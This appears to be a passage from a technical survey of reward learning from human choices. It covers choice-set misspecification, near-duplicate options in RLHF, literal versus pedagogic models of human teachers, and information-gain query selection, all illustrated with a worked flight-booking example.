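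Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. They consider a person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The arm is hard to control, and the best she can do still spills most of the coffee. If the robot assumes that she could have shown it any motion, including one that spills nothing, it infers that she wanted to spill the coffee.

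Their theory assumes that the respondent never errs and that the learner knows it, so β is infinite. The learner's assumed set always includes her answer, and no two trajectories have the same reward. They prove four propositions:

1. A learner that overestimates the choice set has at most as much entropy as one that knows the true set, and a learner that underestimates it has at least as much.
2. At worst, overestimating makes the learner certain of a wrong reward.
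3. At worst, underestimating makes the learner learn nothing.
4. A learner can't expect to discover the choice set by waiting for the respondent to demonstrate all of it, because she will seldom demonstrate the bad options. (This result uses a finite β.) If she has two options whose rewards differ by 1 and her β is 5, the chance that she shows the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 percent.

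The flight example shows the worst cases. With infinite β and the true choice set, the answer B is equally compatible with r2 and r3. If the assistant adds flight D to the set, B becomes impossible under r2, and the assistant becomes certain of r3. If it instead assumes that B was her only option, every candidate gives her answer probability 1, and the posterior equals the prior.

For robots, one proposal is to build a small set of choices from the demonstration itself. The set contains what the person did, versions with random disturbances, versions that need fewer joystick commands, and versions in which she changes the commands less often. If she spilled some coffee but more would spill in the altered versions, the robot infers that she was trying to keep the cup upright.

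In a test of the method, ten students controlled a real robot arm to throw rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker and carry coffee. Each student gave three to five demonstrations per task. The method inferred the reward weights more accurately and had lower regret than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the students could have shown any trajectory. The students also rated what the robot had learned with the method more highly (p < 0.01).

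The study supports the small set only for people who can't show what they want. Jonnavittula and Losey prevented participants from doing so by adding noise to the arm's motion in one task and, in another, by tilting the cup whenever the arm moved across the table. They included no task that participants could do well. A second rival method also used a small set, but one made up only of randomly disturbed versions. It did worse than theirs, so the choice of alternatives matters as well as their number.

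### Why the recommendations conflict

Freedman and colleagues found that adding options to the assumed choice set usually makes a learner underconfident, while Jonnavittula and Losey proved that it makes a learner overconfident. Both can happen at a finite β. Suppose the traveller picks flight B when only A and B are available, and the assistant, using β = 1, assumes that a third flight was also available.

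| Added flight | Share of its likelihood r1 keeps | Share of its likelihood r2 keeps | Probability of r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.860 |
| Daytime for 9 dollars | 96% | 79% | 0.835 |
| Red-eye for 5.50 dollars | 41% | 69% | 0.912 |

The 9-dollar flight is almost as good as B under r2, so a softmax respondent would sometimes pick it by mistake. Including it among the options mainly lowers the probability of her answer under r2, the reward that her answer supports, so the assistant becomes less confident in r2. The cheap red-eye is more appealing under r1, so including it mainly lowers the probability of her answer under r1, and the assistant becomes more confident in r2.

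With infinite β, neither addition changes anything. Her answer has already ruled out r1, and B is still the best flight under r2. In general, when β is infinite, an added option can only rule out a candidate or leave it unchanged, so uncertainty can't grow. The proof of overconfidence starts from the fact that a larger set lowers the likelihood of her answer under every candidate. This is true at any β, but at a finite β the posterior depends on which likelihood falls further. Freedman and colleagues don't report β, but it must have been finite, because their A2 learner was usually less confident than the learner with the true set.

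A finite β doesn't account for the whole disagreement. Jonnavittula and Losey also ran simulations with a range of finite β values in four environments, which included landing a spacecraft and steering three cars one at a time, and the learner with the large set was still overconfident. Their respondents had built-in handicaps, and the learner assumed they could choose any possible trajectory, whereas Freedman and colleagues drew the respondent's and the learner's sets at random from demonstrations that were each best for some reward. The effect of a large set depends on which options the learner adds, so neither result holds for large sets in general.

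The advice about size also rests on different comparisons. Jonnavittula and Losey compare the worst that can happen when the assumed set is strictly too large or strictly too small. Freedman and colleagues compare averages, and the mistake they most want to avoid, B3, involves both leaving out real options and adding false ones. A larger set makes the learner less likely to leave out a real option, but a smaller one also avoids B3 if it contains only options the person certainly had. Since B1 can't occur, such a set can only lead to A1, where the mean regret was 0.04.

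The worst case for a small set is mild at a finite β too. If her answer is the best of K assumed options by her true reward, the softmax gives it a probability of at least 1/K under that reward, whatever β is. One answer can therefore raise the odds of a rival reward against the true one by at most a factor of K. Including an option she never had can raise those odds by any factor, if the option is attractive enough under the true reward. The limit of K applies only when she answers correctly, and the shifts toward a rival can build up over many answers.

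### Near-duplicate options

Even a learner that knows which options the respondent saw can misjudge the set by counting one option several times. Under Luce's axiom, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the odds between two options don't depend on the others. The standard counterexample is a commuter who is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the softmax gives each option a probability of one third, but she would still take the car half the time and split the other half between the buses.

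The same problem arises when two airlines sell seats on one plane under different flight numbers. Suppose B appears twice in the traveller's list. She first decides between A and B with β = 1, then picks one of B's two listings at random. An assistant that treats the three listings as separate options learns too little when she picks B, raising r2 to 0.799 instead of 0.860, and too much when she picks A, lowering r2 to 0.165 instead of 0.234.

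More answers don't correct this. When B is listed k times, each listing gets 1/k of B's share, so the learner underestimates the gap between B and A by (ln k)/β. If the true red-eye penalty is 3 dollars, the assistant infers 2.31 with two listings and 1.90 with three. With three, it books the red-eye, because the 2 dollars A saves exceed the inferred penalty.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, adapted a correction from economics for robots that learn from trajectories, where almost every option has near-copies. They divide each option's weight by the number of options like it:

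$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c)) / n(c)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c')) / n(c')}, \qquad n(c) = \sum_{c' \in C} s(c, c')$$

Here s(c, c') measures how similar two options' features are, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. For the duplicated flight, n is 1 for A and 2 for each listing of B, which restores the posteriors of 0.860 and 0.234.

The correction can also be too large. Suppose a person chooses among four equally good paths, three of which are nearly the same. The softmax gives the fourth path a probability of 25 percent, and the corrected model gives it about 50 percent. If she would take the fourth path less than half the time, the three similar paths count for more than one option to her, and the corrected model divides their weight by too much.

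Bobu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary softmax learns too much from a choice with few near-copies and too little from one with many. The duplicated flight follows this pattern, but there are exceptions. If the duplicated option is a third one that appeals most under the reward her answer supports, the extra copies count against that reward. The learner then learns too little, even though the option she picked has no copies.

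The correction also requires the modeller to decide which options count as similar. An algorithm may treat two daytime flights whose prices differ by 2 dollars as similar when the traveller sees them as very different. The slider for the red-eye weight, described earlier, raises the same question. When three of its four positions booked flight B, the posterior fell to 0.755. Treating those three positions as duplicates brings it back to 0.860, which is right if she is choosing between flights, but not if she sometimes moves the slider carelessly.

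### Duplicates in questions about text

In explicit questions, duplicates cause problems mainly when there are more than two options. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) studies this for language models, whose responses often have the same meaning but slightly different wording. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer one kind of response, 40 percent prefer another, and a question offers two responses of the first kind and one of the second. If the 60 percent divide evenly, the three responses get 30, 30 and 40 percent of the choices, and fitting the softmax to these choices gives the highest reward to the less popular kind.

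They confirmed the effect by training a real reward model on the choices of simulated respondents. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers to whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 also simulated the respondents, who picked a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time. When each query offered one answer from each model, the reward model learned to score the GPT-4 answers higher. When each query offered one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it learned to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The softmax implies this reversal because three GPT-4 answers that share 70 percent of the choices get about 23 percent each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30 percent.

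Xu and colleagues also proved how large a majority must be to prevent the reversal. If each query offers four responses, drawn at random from a pool in which 80 percent are of the popular kind, the learner gets the order right only if more than about 66 percent of people prefer that kind. With two responses per query, any majority is enough.

Even when people compare only two options at a time, the set of options can change the ranking if the learner fits one reward function to many options and to people who disagree. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) builds on an earlier result that the usual fit, with a penalty on large rewards, ranks options by their average win rate against all the others. Suppose 60 percent of travellers prefer flight Y to flight X, 75 percent prefer X to Z, and 60 percent prefer Y to Z. Y wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average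 and X wins 57.5 percent, so Y ranks first. If Z appears twice, X's average rises to 63.3 percent while Y's stays at 60, so X ranks first although nobody's preferences have changed.

To remedy this, Procaccia and colleagues weight each option by the share of all possible options that lie closer to it than to any other option in the data. Near-duplicates then split one share between them. They prove that with these weights, the effect of adding a copy of an option on the learned rewards approaches zero as the copy gets closer to the original, provided that each person's rewards vary smoothly with the options' features.

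In one test, language models acted as annotators for descriptions of Paris and differed in how much they favored food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicate descriptions moved art ahead of romance in the ordinary fit but barely changed the weighted one. The test shows that the problem can occur, but doesn't establish how often it does. A more recent survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), still treats robustness to near-duplicates as a natural first benchmark for Bradley-Terry reward learning.

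"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" has another meaning in voting theory, where it requires that a group's ranking of two options not depend on a third. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses that meaning when it argues that standard RLHF violates independence. This is consistent with what Xu and colleagues found, because RLHF assumes Luce's condition for individual choices but can produce a ranking that violates the voting condition when people disagree.

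### From demonstrations to explicit questions

The experiments on choice-set mistakes by Freedman and colleagues and by Jonnavittula and Losey used only demonstrations. The same calculations apply to explicit questions, because demonstrations and questions are modeled with the same softmax, but the likely mistakes are different. A person who clicks on a flight doesn't have to operate a joystick, so she can choose any option she has noticed. The assistant's usual mistake is to include flights she overlooked (A2 or B2). B3 also requires her to compare with something that wasn't on the list, as she might in a yes-or-no question. If the assistant asks her to write a reward function from scratch, the choice set is whatever she can think of, much as it is with demonstrations.

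Economists face the same difficulty when they don't know which products a shopper considered. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) describes three approaches: asking people what they considered, treating the set as an unknown in the model, and using their past choices. According to the paper, a model in which people first state what they considered and then choose from that set would be misspecified. The traveller might, for instance, say she never considered D when she had glanced at it and dismissed it, and that dismissal is evidence about her reward.

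The assistant can treat the set as unknown by averaging the likelihood over the possible sets. If it assumes an even chance that she noticed D, the probability that she answers B is 0.451 under r2 and 0.894 under r3. The probability of r3 then rises to 0.66, between the 0.57 for a traveller who missed D and the 0.82 for one who saw it. The number of possible sets doubles with every option she might have missed, so averaging is practical only for short lists.

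The third approach fits the softmax only to options that the person has chosen before, and according to the paper, this needs no further correction. A possible reason is Luce's axiom, under which removing options leaves the odds among the rest unchanged. An assistant that isn't sure whether she noticed D can likewise compare only A with B, which gives 0.57 either way. It then loses whatever she revealed by rejecting D. It must also ignore any answer in which she picks D, because otherwise it would count the evidence for D and discard the evidence against it. The method also fails where the axiom fails, including when some options are duplicates.

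Jonnavittula and Losey's small sets don't have this guarantee, because their robot generates the alternatives after it sees the demonstration and makes them clumsier. Whatever the person did better than these alternatives then looks intentional to the robot. That helps when she was struggling with the controls, but it can mislead the robot when she did something well without caring about it.

When the assistant can ask explicit questions, it can often avoid the problem by asking directly about an option the person may not have noticed. If it asks her to choose between B and D, r2 and r3 predict opposite answers, each with probability 0.82. Her answer then favours r2 or r3 over the other by about 4.5 to 1, whether or not she noticed D the first time.

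## Deciding whether the person is answering or teaching

A learner given the traveller's β and choice set can still misinterpret her answer if she picked the flight to teach the learner, not because she wants it.

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a cook. When she is only making dinner, she handles raw chicken as efficiently as she safely can. If a beginner is watching, she may wash her hands where he can see, so that he learns to keep raw meat away from other food.

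### Two kinds of respondent, two kinds of learner

A literal respondent picks what is best by her own reward, with noise, as in the calculations so far. A pedagogic respondent picks what will best teach the learner her reward. A literal learner assumes that every respondent is literal, and a pedagogic learner assumes that every respondent is pedagogic. (Some papers call the pedagogic learner "pragmatic", by analogy with a listener who considers why a speaker chose those words.)

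The definitions build on one another. Write P₀ for the literal respondent's choice probabilities, L₀ for the literal learner's posterior, and P₁ and L₁ for their pedagogic counterparts:

$$P_0(c \mid r) \propto \exp(\beta\, r(c)), \qquad L_0(r \mid c) \propto P_0(c \mid r)\,P(r)$$

$$P_1(c \mid r) \propto L_0(r \mid c)^{\alpha}, \qquad L_1(r \mid c) \propto P_1(c \mid r)\,P(r)$$

Each respondent's probabilities add up to 1 over the options c, and each learner's add up to 1 over the candidate rewards r. The pedagogic respondent considers how a literal learner would update after each possible answer, and favours answers that lead it to assign high probability to the true reward. The strength of this preference is set by α. At α = 0 she answers at random, and in the limit as α goes to infinity she always gives the answer that teaches best. The recursion could continue with a respondent who teaches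 the pedagogic learner, but most of the research stops here.

### Grass and pavement

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which of the two assumptions does less harm when it is wrong. In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on pavement and has to work out from one demonstration whether it may also walk on grass. If grass is forbidden, the person takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, both routes are equally good, so a literal person takes each half the time. A pedagogic person takes the grass, because only that route shows the robot that grass is allowed. (This assumes a very large α. At α = 1 she would take the grass 75 percent of the time.)

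Suppose the robot starts with even odds. If the person walks on grass, both kinds of learner are certain that grass is allowed. If she walks on pavement, the literal learner gives "forbidden" a probability of two thirds, while the pedagogic learner is certain that grass is forbidden. We can compare the four pairs by their log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the truth. A perfect score is 0, and lower is worse.

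| Learner | Person | Score if grass is allowed | Score if grass is forbidden | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0 | −0.41 | −0.20 |
| Literal | Literal | −0.55 | −0.41 | −0.48 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |

The infinite loss occurs when a literal person happens to take the pavement even though grass is allowed. The pedagogic learner wrongly assumes she chose her route to teach it, so it assigns the truth zero probability. The literal learner makes a milder mistake with a pedagogic person, learning less from her walk on the pavement than it could have.

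### Why the order holds in general

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order in any game where the person and the learner share a payoff. Write U(P, L) for the payoff when respondent P meets learner L. Then

$$U(P_1, L_1) \ge U(P_1, L_0) \ge U(P_0, L_0) \ge U(P_0, L_1)$$

The proof needs one fact for each inequality:

- The pedagogic learner is the best response to the pedagogic respondent, so no other learner does better with her.
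- Teaching improves on literal behaviour, or at least does no worse, when the learner is literal.
- The literal learner is the best response to the literal respondent.

The log score satisfies the two conditions on the learner, because a learner maximises its expected log score by reporting the correct posterior. The condition on the respondent is weak, since her teaching only has to leave a literal learner no worse off than her ordinary behaviour would. A respondent with an α close to 0 fails even this condition, because she answers almost at random.

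The inequalities also allow ties. If the payoff in the grass example depends only on whether the robot's best guess is right, both learners always make the same guess, so it makes no difference which one you choose. That guess is right every time with a pedagogic person and 75 percent of the time with a literal one.

Assuming a shared payoff limits where the model applies. A traveller wants her assistant to learn what she likes, but a crowd worker who earns a fixed amount per answer may mostly want to finish.

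The theorem shows that a literal learner with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with a literal person. This doesn't mean that the literal assumption is always better, because if everyone teaches, the pedagogic learner does at least as well as the literal one. If the robot allows for a 10 percent lapse rate, its pedagogic version is never completely certain. That version scores −0.05 with a pedagogic person and −0.79 with a literal one. The literal learner scores −0.20 and −0.48 respectively, so the pedagogic learner scores higher on average if more than about 67 percent of people teach.

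### What people do when asked to teach

Ho and colleagues studied this in 2016 with sixty online participants, excluding two because of missing data. The participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or lose them 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. Everyone learned from the instructions which colours were safe. One group only had to cross the grid. The other was told that someone else would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as a bonus.

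The teaching group took odd routes. They stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, visited more kinds of safe tile, and went back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group. Steps on safe tiles carried no penalty, so these routes did not lower their own earnings, which did not differ significantly from the other group's.

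Such behaviour looks careless under a literal model. Ho and colleagues fitted a softmax to each group separately for each of the eight reward functions. For four of the functions, the fitted β was lower in the teaching group, in one case about 3 instead of 50. But the detours weren't random errors. The pedagogic model fitted the teaching group better than the softmax did, even though the softmax's β could be lowered to account for random errors.

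A literal learner still benefited from the detours. Ho and colleagues gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that people are just doing the task. Overall, it inferred the weights more accurately from the teaching group's routes. This result is evidence from human data for the middle inequality in the ranking.

In a separate experiment, in which sixty people each had to reach one of three goals, Ho and colleagues found teaching that their model did not predict. For two of the goals, people who were asked to teach took the path that set their goal apart from the others more often, as the model predicts. For the third, the model predicts no difference between the groups, but the teaching group swerved more often on the way (p = 0.03). Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have swerved to signal a move straight towards the goal. A pedagogic learner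 whose model doesn't include such signals could easily misread them.

### The literal learner did no worse with people who were teaching

Milli and Dragan used the tile data to compare the two learners. In their model, each step earns the pedagogic respondent the usual reward plus a bonus proportional to how much the step raises the literal learner's belief in the true reward function. They took the model's settings from earlier work by Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them so that the model's routes would resemble human ones. Each learner then picked the most probable of the eight reward functions, and Milli and Dragan measured how often it was right.

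As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic learner did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal learner also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with the teaching group, though that difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic learner didn't gain its expected advantage, even with people who had instructions and a financial reason to teach. It did gain that advantage with simulated respondents who followed the pedagogic model exactly.

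One possible reason is that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching. Milli and Dragan found that the literal model fitted better for 89.7 percent of the people who were just doing the task, but the pedagogic model fitted better for only 70.0 percent of the teaching group. The teaching group had about thirty people, so its share could easily be off by 15 percentage points. They then simulated a population in which 70.0 percent teach and the rest are literal. The pedagogic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

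They also tried a model in which each person follows the pedagogic model with some probability at each step and the literal model otherwise. The best single probability for the whole teaching group was 0.5. When every simulated person used that value, the pedagogic learner was still right 97 percent of the time. When each used the probability fitted to one real participant, the learner's accuracy fell to 90 percent again. Differences between people therefore reduced accuracy more than uniform mixing did.

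This explains only part of the result, because in the simulations the pedagogic learner still beat the literal one even at 90 percent. The pedagogic learner had no such lead with real people, so they must also depart from the pedagogic model in other ways, and the literal learner must be more robust to those departures. Milli and Dragan do not identify them. Departures like the unpredicted swerves could be responsible, though the swerves come from the other experiment.

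Milli and Dragan tried giving the pedagogic learner the mixed model, which fits the teaching group far better than either pure model. The learner's accuracy did not improve, because a model can predict people's behaviour better without being better for inferring their rewards. They suggest instead building learners that are easier for people to teach.

The test covers only one task with eight candidate rewards, and the participants believed they were teaching another person. People may teach a machine differently, especially if they have little idea how it learns.

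### The case for assuming that people teach

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) argued for the pedagogic learner two years before Milli and Dragan's test. Its respondent wants the team to do well, and she teaches only because a better-informed robot is more useful. She chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q), where Q is the future reward the team can expect after that action, taking into account how the action changes the robot's beliefs. The robot uses the same probabilities to update its beliefs. Since Q depends on how the robot will interpret her actions, and that interpretation depends on Q, the method looks for a Q and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

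In one test with simulated cooks, the cook wants soup, but the robot believes that she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. The pedagogic learner treats the wait as evidence for soup, because someone who wanted salad and knew about the robot's uncertainty would have added the spinach. The literal learner never infers that she wants soup, although the cook does the same things with both learners.

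With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pedagogic pair cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time and the literal pair 46 percent. At β = 1 the figures were 29 and 24 percent, so a noisy cook gains little from teaching. The robot had the correct model of the cook in both pairs, so the experiment measures the benefit of the pedagogic assumption when it is right, but not how much worse the robot does when it wrongly assumes the cook is teaching.

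Another difficulty, which Fisac and colleagues point out, is that there can be more than one consistent way to teach and interpret. A person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object and a red one for a red object, or the reverse, and either convention works if the person and the robot both follow it. If they follow different ones, the robot gets every request wrong. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the natural convention, but this doesn't follow from the equations.

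Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, respond to Milli and Dragan directly. They show that a literal learner can be too slow to correct. Suppose an action is one of k equally good actions under the true goal and one of m under a rival goal, and everything that is best under the true goal is also best under the rival. If the learner starts with a probability b for the true goal, then after seeing the action it can't go above

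$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}$$

however rational it believes the person to be. The grass example has this structure. If grass is forbidden, only the pavement is best, so k = 1. If it is allowed, both routes are, so m = 2. From even odds the limit is two thirds, as before. If the robot starts with less than a one-third probability that grass is forbidden, a walk on the pavement leaves that probability below one half, so the person can't persuade it with a single demonstration. In their block-building example, the literal robot then completes the wrong structure whatever she does. The pedagogic learner can become certain of the right goal after one action, whatever it believed before, provided the person is fully rational and teaches as the model assumes.

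The limit applies to one action at a time. In the grass example, each further walk on the pavement doubles the odds that grass is forbidden, so a robot that starts out 20 percent sure of this becomes more than 50 percent sure on the third walk. If the person can repeat herself, the limit only delays the robot's learning, though the delay matters when the robot could make a mistake before the third walk.

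Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also argue that the pedagogic learner gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do. But it responds just as strongly to arbitrary choices. In the block-building example, a literal person whose goal permits either of two moves will make the misleading one half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then be sure of the wrong goal. Their analysis relies on theory and simulations, and doesn't measure how often this would happen with real people.

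Another later study supports pedagogic pairs without testing the mismatch. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained two agents to stack blocks in a simulation with 35 possible goals. During training, each agent earned a bonus when it could infer its own goal from its own movements. This made the teacher's demonstrations less ambiguous and helped the learner learn faster, especially when there were few demonstrations. Both agents were artificial, and the teacher told the learner whether each guess about the goal was right.

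### Inferring something from what she leaves out

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test with people who answer two-option queries. Each respondent picks one of two mushrooms and also says which features mattered. The learner assumes that she would have mentioned anything important, so it treats the features she leaves out as irrelevant to that choice. It swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms and adds the new pair to its data as another comparison with the same answer.

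In Peng and colleagues' user study, 36 people in three groups of twelve answered 30 queries each. One group only compared mushrooms, another also compared them feature by feature, and the third did both and described which features mattered. The descriptions led to more accurate reward functions than the other two methods, most clearly when few features mattered. People who gave descriptions did not report significantly more frustration than those who only compared mushrooms. This evidence is encouraging, but participants had been shown the reward functions to use, so they could easily list all the important features. The error bars also reflect variation across repeated training runs, which is little guide to how much the results would vary with other people.

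Someone answering from her own preferences may mention only the first reason that comes to mind. Suppose r2 is right, and the traveller picks an 8-dollar daytime flight over a 9-dollar red-eye. The daytime flight is better on both price and departure time, but she mentions only the price. The learner wrongly takes this to mean that departure time doesn't matter, so it swaps the departure times and adds a made-up answer in which she prefers an 8-dollar red-eye to a 9-dollar daytime flight. At β = 1, her real answer favours r2 by only 1.3 to 1, while the made-up one favours r1 by 6.1 to 1. Together, they lower the probability of r2 from 0.5 to 0.18.

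### How much room a reward query leaves for teaching

None of these experiments measured how much people teach when they answer ordinary reward queries, so the rest of this section is an inference from the formulas. They suggest that how much people teach depends mainly on the form of the question.

A choice between two options can carry at most one bit of information, so a person can teach little through it. In the original flight query, with even odds and β = 1, a literal traveller with r2 answers B 73 percent of the time, and a pedagogic one with α = 1 answers B 79 percent of the time. After the answer B, the literal learner gives r2 a probability of 0.860 and the pedagogic learner gives it 0.836, so the choice between the two learners hardly matters.

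Whether the traveller is answering or teaching matters more when the candidate reward functions rank the flights the same way. Suppose the assistant is sure that she minds red-eyes and only needs to learn whether the penalty is 3 dollars or 6. If it is 3, she prefers B, but answering B raises a literal learner's probability of 6. Answering A, the red-eye, would raise its probability of 3 from 0.5 to 0.94. A traveller who understands this will say she wants A even though she prefers B.

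Such an answer works only if she is right about what the assistant is considering. If the assistant also thinks the penalty may be zero, and starts with equal probabilities for all three, her answer A raises the probability of zero to 0.75. The mean penalty is then 78 cents, and the assistant will book her on the 6-dollar red-eye. With two options, a strategic answer that differs from the literal one must be its opposite, so a literal learner will infer a preference she doesn't have.

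Larger choice sets give her more ways to teach. Suppose a list contains A, B and a 9-dollar daytime flight E with another airline, and the traveller, whose reward is r2, wants only to convey that she dislikes red-eyes. A literal learner would infer the same thing about r1 and r2 from either B or E, so under the pedagogic formula she picks E as often as B, although E costs a dollar more. If she picks E, an assistant that is also inferring her airline preferences will favour "r2 plus 3 dollars for E's airline" over r2 by 4 to 1.

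Questions that ask the traveller to set a weight leave her the most room to teach, because several settings can lead to the same booking. Suppose again that the penalty is either 3 or 6, and that the slider has positions 0, −1, −3 and −4. Her true penalty is 3, and she sets the slider to −3 to show this. A literal learner uses only the fact that this setting books flight B, so it lowers the probability that the penalty is 3 from 0.5 to 0.43.

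The pedagogic formula doesn't help here. It predicts that a traveller with a penalty of 3 will set the slider to 0 or −1 about 69 percent of the time at α = 1, because booking the red-eye distinguishes her from someone with a penalty of 6. It is hard to imagine anyone using a slider that way. She is far more likely to follow the convention that a setting of −3 means a penalty of 3, which the formula doesn't include. A learner that assumes this convention will infer her penalty correctly, but it will misread a traveller with a penalty of 6 who drags the slider until the assistant books B and stops at −3.

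One advantage of the literal reading with sliders is that some exaggeration doesn't mislead the learner. A traveller who worries about ending up on a red-eye might choose −4 when −3 would be accurate. Since both settings lead to the same flight, a literal learner draws the same conclusion from either.

The designer of a query can also influence which kind of answer she gets. In experiments by Ho and colleagues, instructions and a bonus changed people's routes. Those results and Milli and Dragan's support asking people to teach when they give demonstrations, and then interpreting the demonstrations literally. When the query is a choice between two flights, teaching can add little and may reverse the answer, so it seems safer for the assistant to ask the traveller which flight she would take if she had to book now.

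## Choosing the next question and the person to ask

The assistant can set the fares in its queries, and the fares affect how much it learns from the traveller's answer. It can use the noise model to calculate the expected amount before asking. The usual measure is information gain, which is how much one answer is expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty about the reward. Uncertainty is measured as entropy in bits, and a fair coin flip has 1 bit.

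By Bayes' rule, P(r | a) / P(r) equals P(a | r) / P(a) for any answer a to a query Q. The expected logarithm of the first ratio is the information gain, so the learner can compute it from the second:

$$I(Q) = \sum_r P(r) \sum_a P(a \mid r) \log_2 \frac{P(a \mid r)}{P(a)} = H(a) - \sum_r P(r)\, H(a \mid r)$$

H(a) is the learner's uncertainty about what the respondent will answer. The term subtracted from it is the respondent's own uncertainty, measured by how unpredictable her answer would be, on average, to someone who knew her reward. A good question is therefore one that the respondent finds easy but whose answer the learner can't predict.

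With even odds on r1 and r2 and β = 1, the queries compare as follows, in bits:

| Query | Learner's uncertainty | Respondent's expected uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-eye for 6 dollars or daytime for 8 | 0.984 | 0.684 | 0.300 |
| Red-eye for 6 dollars or daytime for 7.50 | 1 | 0.685 | 0.315 |
| Daytime for 6 dollars or daytime for 8 | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0 |
| The same flight twice | 1 | 1 | 0 |
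| Round trip with two red-eyes for 12 dollars or by day for 15 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.725 |

Asking the traveller to choose between two daytime flights at different prices doesn't help distinguish r1 from r2, because both rewards agree about those flights. The round-trip question is the most informative because r2 subtracts 3 dollars for each red-eye, so the better option is worth 3 dollars more under either reward and the traveller seldom chooses the worse one.

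### Why identical options can look like a good question

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed information gain as a replacement for volume removal, then a popular way to choose questions for robots. Volume removal multiplies each candidate's probability by the likelihood of the answer and looks at how much of the total disappears before rescaling. An answer a removes 1 − P(a), so the expected amount is

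$$\sum_a P(a)\,[1 - P(a)] = 1 - \sum_a P(a)^2$$

With K options, the sum of squares is at least 1/K, and it equals 1/K when all the answers are equally likely. K identical options make them equally likely whatever the reward is, so they attain the maximum. (The published proof squares the probabilities under each candidate before averaging, while the objective averages first, but the bound holds either way.)

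In the flight example, offering the same flight twice removes half the volume on average, as much as the round-trip question and slightly more than the original query's 0.489. Volume removal has no term for the respondent's own uncertainty, so it doesn't distinguish a question that divides the candidates from one she answers at random. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck at another question first.

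### Tests with simulated and real respondents

In 2019 Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car near another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. They drew 100 random reward functions and simulated the answers, choosing each question from 500,000 random pairs. Learning the reward was faster with information gain in all four tasks. The simulated respondents also made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, though only slightly fewer than with random questions.

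They also tried adding an "about equal" answer, which becomes more likely as the reward gap shrinks. This sped up learning with both criteria. In the traveller example, adding this answer raises the original query's information gain from 0.300 to 0.349 bits under their formula, with the sensitivity parameter set to 1 as in the simulations.

Fifteen people then answered questions about the car and the tossing robot, and twelve about a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 chosen by each criterion, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). For the car and the tossing robot, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

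These studies did not include random questions for comparison, so they may mainly show how bad volume removal is. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues ran a better test a year later, in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020). They asked ten people to teach a robot a kind of mini-golf in which each person had assigned her own scores to eight targets. They used the same criterion, but with normally distributed noise instead of logistic noise. After 15 questions, the learner correctly predicted 74 percent of each person's answers to new comparisons when it had chosen its questions, and 62 percent when the questions were random (p < 0.05). A learner that chose its questions but allowed only linear rewards also scored 62 percent, because no linear reward can favour a target in the middle, whatever questions are asked.

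Researchers still choose questions by information gain. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated learner needed about 958 random questions to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10 percent, and 563 when it chose them by information gain. With a different rule, Boundary Lookahead, it needed 413. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends information gain to rewards represented by neural networks, where the difficulty is sampling from the posterior.

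### When to stop asking

Each question takes up the respondent's time. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty, in bits, from each question's information gain, and stop when the result is negative for every question. Suppose the penalty for each question to the traveller is 0.25 bits, and the assistant can ask only about single flights. It asks the 7.50-dollar question, which has an information gain of 0.315 bits. After either answer, the best remaining question has a gain of about 0.197 bits, which is less than the penalty, so the assistant stops.

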